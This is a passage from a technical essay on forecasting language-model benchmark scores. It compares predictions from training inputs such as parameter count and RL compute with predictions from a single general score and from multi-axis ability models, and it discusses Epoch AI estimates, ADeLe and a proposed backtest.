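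### Two models with the same score

Suppose a reference model scores 0 on both knowledge and reasoning. Each tenfold increase in total parameters adds 2 units of knowledge, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 1 unit of reasoning. Model A is a mixture-of-experts model with ten times the reference's total parameters but the same number of active ones, so it took no more compute to pretrain. It scores 2 on knowledge and 0 on reasoning. Model B has the same parameters as the reference but a hundred times its RL compute, so it scores 0 on knowledge and 2 on reasoning.

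Both models get 1 on a single score that weights the two abilities equally. The table shows forecasts for a fact benchmark that neither model has taken, with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 2 | 0 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 2 |
| Overall score | 1 | 1 |
| Single-score forecast | 50% | 50% |
| Two-term forecast | 73% | 27% |

If the two-term model is right, the single score is off by 23 points for each model. The errors have opposite signs, so a forecaster who checked only the average across both models would miss them. On a benchmark that weights knowledge and reasoning equally, both methods would correctly predict 50%.

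The input-indexed model's own weakness is that it has to assume how much ability each FLOP adds. Suppose a developer improves its RL method so that each FLOP improves reasoning as much as four did before, and the forecaster doesn't notice. The base-10 logarithm of 4 is 0.6, so the language model's reasoning ability is 0.6 units higher than the forecast assumes. A predicted score of 50% on a reasoning benchmark should have been 65%.

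A single score reflects part of this improvement because it comes from tests of the finished model. Suppose a model's knowledge and reasoning would both have been 1 under the old method, and the new method raises only its reasoning, to 1.6, for an overall score of 1.3. On benchmarks with a difficulty of 1, the single score predicts 57% for both facts and reasoning. The true scores are 50% and 65%, so the prediction is 7 points too high on facts and 8 points too low on reasoning. The input-indexed forecast is right about facts but 15 points too low on reasoning.

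The forecaster could correct this by testing the new model on one reasoning benchmark and adjusting the estimate of the developer's efficiency, much as Maia Polo and colleagues do for a new family. The forecast would then depend on scores as well as inputs, and the forecaster could make it only once the model exists.

### What developers have disclosed

The knowledge term is easy to calculate for some open models. DeepSeek states that its V4 Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and that its V4 Flash model has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active. It pretrained both on more than 32 trillion tokens. The formula from the first section therefore gives at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining compute for Pro and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for Flash.

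Figures for RL compute are harder to find. *DeepSeek V4*, an unofficial technical comparison, puts the earlier V3.2 model's post-training compute at over 10% of its pretraining compute and lists the V4 figure as unspecified.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has been unusually open about how it divides training compute. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says that Cursor used 20 times more RL than for Composer 1 on the same pretrained model, and that post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85% of the compute went into additional training and RL on top of an open base model. If the other 15% is the base model's pretraining, the later stages used almost six times as much compute. But "additional training" may include further pretraining, as it did for Composer 2, so one can't enter the 85% into the formula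 as RL compute.

There is less public information about the training compute of the leading closed models. In a September 2026 summary, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also reported that compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Either growth has slowed at the top, or larger runs have taken place without enough public information to estimate them. None of the data insights Epoch AI lists from mid-September to mid-November 2026 is an estimate of a single model's training compute.

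Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and inference. These company-wide totals provide little information about a single model. GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thought GPT-5 likely took more compute to develop in total, including experiments, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was growing from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

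Compute estimates for single models, where they exist, can be very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, sorts them into three levels of confidence, with 90% intervals that extend by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 1 unit of ability, a forecast of 50% becomes a range of 38% to 62% at the highest confidence level, 27% to 73% at the middle one and 18% to 82% at the lowest. These ranges include only the error in the compute estimate.

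When a developer reveals too little about hardware or data, Epoch AI may infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Using that estimate to predict benchmark scores would be circular and would make the forecast look more accurate than it is. Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude these estimates from analyses of compute and benchmarks.

### Adding up unlike FLOP

Even perfect records would leave the problem of combining them. In 2025, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's AI Policy Perspectives newsletter argued that total training compute had become a poor guide to capability. Epoch AI's own totals add pretraining and post-training FLOP without weighting them. (The database documentation describes a separate column for fine-tuning, so a forecaster has to check what each total contains.)

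Their example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows how misleading it can be to add pretraining and RL compute together. RL took the model from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024 with about a fifth of its base model's pretraining compute. A forecaster who used total FLOP would have recorded a 20% increase in compute. At 1 unit of ability per tenfold increase, that predicts a rise from 10% to just under 11%. The actual gain was about 3.1 units.

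A separate RL term avoids this error, but RL FLOP can also differ in their effect, as they did with numerical precision in Khatri and colleagues' runs. When another model grades the answers, training and running that model also takes compute, which the usual totals leave out.

Converting chip time to FLOP adds more uncertainty. In March 2026, Epoch AI assumed that chips run at 15% to 35% of their maximum speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in RL. The RL range spans a factor of four, so a developer's published GPU-hours could leave the forecaster as uncertain as the unnoticed improvement did in the earlier example.

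Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, makes it unclear which models' compute to count. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with fine-tuning and RL, then transferred their skills to the final model. A forecast of V4's math scores would leave out the RL behind those skills if it counted only the final model's own training, but would include compute used for other subjects if it counted all the specialists' RL.

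Counting the compute used to generate the training data doesn't solve this. Ruan and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained partly on text written by other models, were far more capable than expected from their training compute. They suspect this is because the compute figures leave out the generation of that text. For the later phi-4, Epoch AI estimates that generating the text took about 25% as much compute as pretraining. If the earlier models were similar, including it would move them by only about a tenth of a unit on the base-10 logarithmic scale. Much of the benefit probably came from the quality of the models that wrote the text, which can't be measured by counting the FLOP used to train the Phi models.

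Developers have increased pretraining and RL together, which makes their separate effects harder to estimate. If the logarithms of the two inputs correlate at 0.9 across models, the standard error of each effect is about 2.3 times what it would be with uncorrelated inputs, and a researcher would need roughly five times as many models to get the same precision.

Suppose the true gains are 0.5 units for ten times more pretraining and 1 unit for ten times more RL, but the fit swaps the two. The forecast is still correct when developers increase both tenfold, because the total is 1.5 units either way. But if a developer increases only RL, as Cursor did with Composer 1.5, the forecast is too low. For a tenfold increase in RL starting from a score of 50%, it would be 62% instead of 73%.

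## Do training inputs predict untested abilities better than a single score?

The forecast from training inputs did better for models A and B because the example assumed that knowledge and reasoning follow separate inputs. To show that it does better for real models, researchers have to test it on scores they didn't use to fit it. They use several such tests, some much easier to pass than others.

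### Four kinds of prediction

A forecaster can hide different parts of a table of benchmark scores and try to predict them.

| What the forecaster predicts | What the fit can still use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A missing score | The model's other scores, and other models' scores on that benchmark | An existing model on MATH, when its AIME score is in the table |
| A new model | Older models' scores on the same benchmarks | The next GPT model on GPQA |
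| A new benchmark | The same models' scores on other benchmarks | An existing model on a new fact-recall test |
| Scores after a change in training method | Models trained the old way | The first reasoning models, using only data on ordinary ones |

A missing benchmark score is the easiest to predict. A model that did well on AIME almost certainly did well on MATH too, and a forecaster can predict this without knowing why.

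Predicting a new model's abilities is harder, but it may not show whether training inputs predict better than a single score, because both forecasts can be accurate as long as developers keep increasing pretraining and RL together.

A claim about untested abilities needs evidence from a new benchmark, to check whether an estimate of ability carries over to unfamiliar questions, and from a change in training method, to check whether a forecast still works when the training inputs stop rising together.

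### One score against pretraining compute

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* compares a general score with compute as predictors of newer models' performance. The researchers divided 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard into four groups by release date. They fitted each method on the oldest group to predict the second, on the oldest two to predict the third, and on the oldest three to predict the fourth.

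For each of the leaderboard's six benchmarks, they calculated a general score from the other five and used a logistic curve to turn it into a forecast. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points, compared with 10.2 for forecasts from pretraining compute and 14.6 for forecasts from release date. So for models that already had some scores, one general score predicted performance on another benchmark better than compute did.

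That advantage doesn't apply to a model nobody has tested, because the forecaster has to predict the general score as well. The researchers tried this for the best models of each period. Their benchmark predictions had a typical error of 10.5 points when they predicted the general score from compute, and 8.2 when they predicted it from release date. Predicting the benchmark directly from compute gave an error of 11.9 points. Few models count as the best of their period, so these differences are uncertain. Release date may have done well because newer models also have better data and methods, which a FLOP count doesn't measure.

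The test uses new models, but all six benchmarks were already in the fit. The compute figures include pretraining but not RL or inference. The result is therefore evidence against forecasting from pretraining FLOP alone, which few supporters of the separate-inputs hypothesis would recommend for reasoning tests.

### Adding model size to measured abilities

A forecaster can also use an input and measured scores together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* does this with parameter count. Its "structured capabilities model" has two parts:

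- abilities = *w* × log(parameters) + a remainder for each language model
- transformed score = *L* × abilities + an error for each test

There are five abilities, with *w* describing how strongly each one rises with model size and *L* describing how much each test depends on each ability. The remainder allows two models of the same size to differ. The error term, which principal component analysis lacks, accounts for quirks of a single test, such as a confusing answer format.

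The transformation undoes the logistic curve and allows for guessing. Apart from a rescaling for each test, it is

log((score − guessing rate) / (1 − score))

On a test with two options per question, guessing scores 50% on average. A score of 75% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, so it converts to 0. A score of 90% converts to 1.4.

The data cover 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 subtasks of BBH, including counting objects, spotting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. Model size alone explained 52% of the variance in scores on the subtask it predicted best, which involves humorous misspellings of names, and 12% on the one it predicted worst, a puzzle about who is lying.

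The thesis first compares its structured model with ordinary factor analysis. Factor analysis, run on untransformed scores without a size term, found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks share. This factor rose with model size (R² of 0.47). In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The thesis concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size and that including size explicitly shows that the general ability is illusory.

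The thesis's own results don't support that explanation. It also fitted a version with the transformation but without the size term, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor had already broken up without the size term, so the transformation must have caused most of the change. Size also leaves much of the overlap between subtasks unexplained. The average rank correlation between them was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after controlling for size.

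Adding size improved two measures of fit that penalise each extra estimated parameter, as one would expect if size carries any information about scores. But the version without size was slightly better by the usual measures of absolute fit.

The comparison with Ruan and colleagues' method is closer to a forecast. The thesis hid one subtask at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and predicted scores on the hidden subtask. The table shows the average squared error on the transformed scale.

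| Forecast based on | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured model (size and measured abilities) | 1.16 |
| Principal components of the measured scores | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

The structured model did better than the principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in error could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). That test doesn't account for which subtask each error came from. Comparing the two methods subtask by subtask gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still weak evidence. One subtask, about fitting events into a schedule, accounts for 70% of the total difference. Without it, the average error is 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for the principal components.

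The larger gap is between predictions from the measured abilities and predictions from size alone. Many leaderboard models share a base model and differ only in post-training. Scores on the other subtasks can distinguish these models even though they are the same size. Adding size to those scores did not clearly improve the predictions. However, parameter count is only one training input, and a record of each model's post-training might have helped more.

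The hidden subtasks were also only partly new. The thesis used the scores of the weakest 80% of models on each subtask to estimate how much it depends on each ability, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. All 19 subtasks come from the same benchmark and use the same multiple-choice format, in which models can't reason before answering. The result therefore shows how well abilities carry over between similar tests, with no change in training method.

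### Four axes instead of one

In September 2026, researchers rebuilt the Epoch Capabilities Index with four abilities per model. Each benchmark has a weight for every ability, and the logistic curve, which starts at the guessing rate, turns the weighted sum into a score. The fit is Bayesian, so it begins with stated assumptions and produces a range of plausible values for each ability. The table also includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers.

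The researchers used leave-one-out prediction to compare this four-axis version with a single-axis one. This method estimates how well each version predicts a score when that score is hidden. It takes the logarithm of the probability density that the version gives to each true score, then adds up these logarithms. A gain of 1 on a single score means about 2.7 times as much density at the true value. Across the whole table, the total for four axes was about 1,000 higher than for one, with a standard error of 33.

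This is strong evidence that using more than one dimension helps to fill in missing scores. It is weaker evidence about differences between language models, because the single dimension had to rank people and models together. Most people easily solve visual puzzles that many models fail, while models answer specialist science questions that most people get wrong. No single ranking can reproduce both patterns, so some of the gain from adding dimensions comes from differences between people and models.

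The test is also easier than it sounds, because the table lists the same model at different levels of thinking effort as separate entries. When the fit predicts a model's score on a benchmark at high effort, the table may still include that model's score on the same benchmark at medium effort.

Only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six per test-taker, and the fit has to estimate four abilities from them. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The researchers therefore assumed that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same axes, although four of them still placed some groups of people and some older models differently.

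The assumptions contributed little to the predictive gain. A four-axis fit without them scored only about 107 below the final version, even though different runs produced different axes. A fit can evidently predict missing scores well even if its axes don't match any particular abilities, so the gain can't confirm that the researchers named the axes correctly.

The names of the axes don't match the separate-inputs hypothesis either. The researchers call one axis "Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning". The benchmarks that define it include FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, and WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons. If pretraining drove one axis and RL another, these two benchmarks should define different axes. Perhaps they share one because models released in the same years improved at both, or because both contrast models with people. The other axes cover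 abstract puzzles, long tasks such as software work, and older question-answering tests that recent models have mostly not taken.

The researchers also tried multiplying the contributions of the abilities instead of adding them, which would suit many GPQA questions, but the fit did not converge. An intermediate version worked only under heavy constraints and predicted worse. There may be too few scores per model to fit a more realistic formula.

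The index has not yet been fitted on an older snapshot and checked against later releases, a test left for future work. Until that test is done, the gain of 1,000 applies only to missing scores.

### Forecasting from what a question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) start from the questions rather than from training inputs or a general factor. Their method, ADeLe, rates each question on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences, and how long a competent person would need. Most ratings run from 0 to 5, and 5 also covers anything harder.

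The researchers wrote a rubric for each demand and had GPT-4o use them to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people. A nineteenth number measures how hard it is to guess the answer.

A language model's ability on one of these scales is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences. A model with an ability of 4 in reasoning and 2 in natural sciences should usually fail a question that demands 1 in reasoning and 4 in natural sciences, however good its average score is. Unlike a position on Epoch's index, a model's abilities don't depend on which other models are in the comparison.

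Across 15 models, the knowledge abilities mostly rose with model size. Logical and quantitative reasoning were clearly higher in models trained to write long chains of reasoning, including small ones that had learned from a larger model's answers. This further supports the weak form of the separate-inputs hypothesis, with a method that can separate the demands of questions within one benchmark. The reasoning-trained models also did better on questions about what other people think or want, although the battery had only about 300 of these. Because the finished models differ in many ways, comparing them can't isolate the effect of RL.

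The researchers trained a separate statistical predictor for each language model. It uses a question's 19 numbers to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly. They measured each predictor's accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

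The predictor's average AUROC was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks, and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Another predictor, based on the wording of the questions, fell from 0.81 on familiar tasks to 0.48 on new benchmarks, slightly worse than guessing. It had probably learned which benchmarks were easy for the model, which doesn't help on a new one. Any forecast that has succeeded only at filling in missing scores could fail on new benchmarks in the same way.

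The fall on new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models.

| Language model | Questions answered correctly | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 46% | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's answers | 75% | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 7B, trained on R1's answers | 56% | 0.81 | 0.68 |

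Zhou and colleagues suggest that the battery has too few hard questions to show where the best models fail. That may be true of o1, but it can't easily explain the loss of 0.14 for the smaller Qwen model, which answered only 56% correctly. Llama 3.2 11B answered 46% correctly and lost only 0.03. Perhaps reasoning training improves a model more on questions that resemble its training problems, and two questions with the same ratings can differ in that resemblance. Cheng and colleagues' uneven results after RL on mathematics would fit this explanation, but the ADeLe tests can't confirm it.

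AUROC measures how well a method ranks questions by the model's chance of success. Forecasting a benchmark score requires the average success rate instead, which a predictor can get right while ranking the questions poorly. On new benchmarks, the estimated chances of success were close to the actual success rates, with an average calibration error of 0.04 overall and under 0.02 for o1.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives an accuracy of about 88% on unfamiliar tasks for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This closely matches their AUROC on familiar tasks in the preprint (0.88 and 0.87). AUROC isn't the share of correct predictions, so the 88% may not mean what it appears to mean. (The figures above come from the preprint. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in April.)

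These are real tests on new benchmarks, so they are more relevant than most of the evidence on forecasting. But each predictor is trained on thousands of other results from the same language model whose performance it predicts. ADeLe can therefore help predict how an existing model will do on an untested task, but in this form it can't forecast the performance of a model that doesn't exist yet.

### When inputs add information

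The best argument for relying on scores is that they already reflect undisclosed training inputs. If a developer secretly used ten times more RL, or found a better way to use the same amount, the model will do better on reasoning tests, and a forecaster who has those results may not need to know why.

How much the inputs still add depends on how precisely the scores measure the ability in question. Suppose one estimate comes from inputs and another from scores, and their errors are independent. The best combination gives the inputs a weight of

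(1 / *s*²) / (1 / *s*² + 1 / *t*²)

where *s* is the typical error of the estimate from inputs and *t* that of the estimate from scores. If the inputs are off by 1 unit of ability and a set of mathematics tests by 0.3, the inputs get a weight of 8%, and the combined error is 0.29. That is hardly an improvement on 0.3. If nobody has tested the model on fact recall, the estimate from scores might also be off by 1 unit. The inputs then get half the weight, and the combined error falls to 0.7.

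Training inputs should therefore help most with abilities that existing tests don't cover. For example, a very large mixture-of-experts model with little RL probably knows more obscure facts than its mathematics scores suggest, and a forecaster could predict this from its parameter count without testing its recall. But one good recall test would be more reliable. Forecasters can also keep separate measured scores for recall and reasoning, instead of choosing between training inputs and a single score.

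Before a model is trained, it has no scores, so a forecaster has to use its planned training inputs, the past trend or both. Training inputs are also unaffected by faults in the tests, such as the format problem that probably explains Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's 1% on MATH Level 5. A forecast based on that score would wrongly predict poor results on other mathematics tests, which the model's training inputs give no reason to expect.

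Both approaches make errors when the training method changes. In the previous section's example of more efficient RL, the forecast from training inputs was too low on reasoning. The forecast from a single score was closer on reasoning but also wrong on recall.

Using several measured abilities doesn't fully solve this. The ADeLe Team point out that factor analysis can find an ability only if the models in the sample differ in it. If every model of one generation lacks the ability to sustain a long chain of reasoning, no factor for it will appear in their scores. A forecaster who keeps using axes fitted to that generation will then have no axis for the next generation's main improvement. The team are promoting their own method, but the point follows directly from how factor analysis works. ADeLe's scales come from rubrics, so they can include an ability before models differ in it. The forecaster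 would still have to test the new models, and the results for reasoning models suggest that predictions for new benchmarks would be less reliable.

### A decisive backtest

A backtest applies a forecasting method to the past, using only the information available at the time. September 2024 is a natural cutoff because the first version of o1 came out that month. The test would have four steps:

1. Fit each method on models released before September 2024, then freeze the formulas.
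2. Choose new benchmarks that played no part in the fit, including several tests of obscure facts and several of verifiable reasoning. Give them to the older models to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and slope.
3. Predict how later reasoning models will score on these benchmarks at a stated number of tokens per answer.
4. Measure the errors on the ability scale, separately for recall and reasoning.

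The older models should score well above zero and well below the maximum on the new benchmarks. If they all fail nearly every question, their results can't show whether a benchmark is slightly or much too hard for them.

A fair test should compare forecasts based on at least five things: one general score, separate scores for recall and reasoning, training inputs alone, inputs combined with scores, and release date alone. It needs two rounds. In the first, no method may use any results from the later models, as if forecasting before their release. In the second, every method except inputs alone and release date alone may use the later models' results on the old benchmarks. Without separate rounds, a general score could predict better than training inputs just because it draws on tests of the finished model.

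The input-indexed model is hard to test with the September cutoff because hardly any public model released before then had much RL on verifiable problems. A forecaster can't use the older data to estimate how much ability ten times more RL adds. They would have to choose that number themselves, and anyone choosing it now already knows how well o1 did. Researchers could repeat the test with a later cutoff, such as February 2025, and fit every method to data that includes the first few reasoning models. It would be cleaner to publish forecasts before the next models come out, as Ruan and colleagues did with their formulas.

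The results should also show how much less accurate each forecast becomes on reasoning models. For example, the general score's typical error might rise from 7 points on older models to 15 on reasoning models, while the input-indexed model's error rises from 10 to 12. Training inputs would then predict reasoning models better and lose less accuracy, despite doing worse on older models. If separate measured scores predicted just as well as training inputs, the inputs would be useful mainly before release. If the general score predicted both recall and reasoning as well as any of the alternatives, there would be little reason to use anything more complicated.

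Twenty settings of five models shouldn't count as twenty independent results, because versions of one model tend to share errors. The later models should come from as many developers as possible. They should include some small base models trained with a lot of RL and some large ones trained with little, because the forecasts differ most for these models.

None of the studies described so far has run this test. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* comes closest on new models, but it used familiar benchmarks and had no measure of RL. ADeLe's tests used new benchmarks but familiar models. Someone may have tested new models on new benchmarks, and a developer with private records of its RL runs could have done so without publishing the results.

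The main obstacle for outsiders is the lack of figures for RL compute. They could use a few open models with published training details and treat figures for other models as uncertain. They could also run part of the test without RL figures by checking whether separate recall and reasoning scores predict results on new benchmarks better than one general score does.
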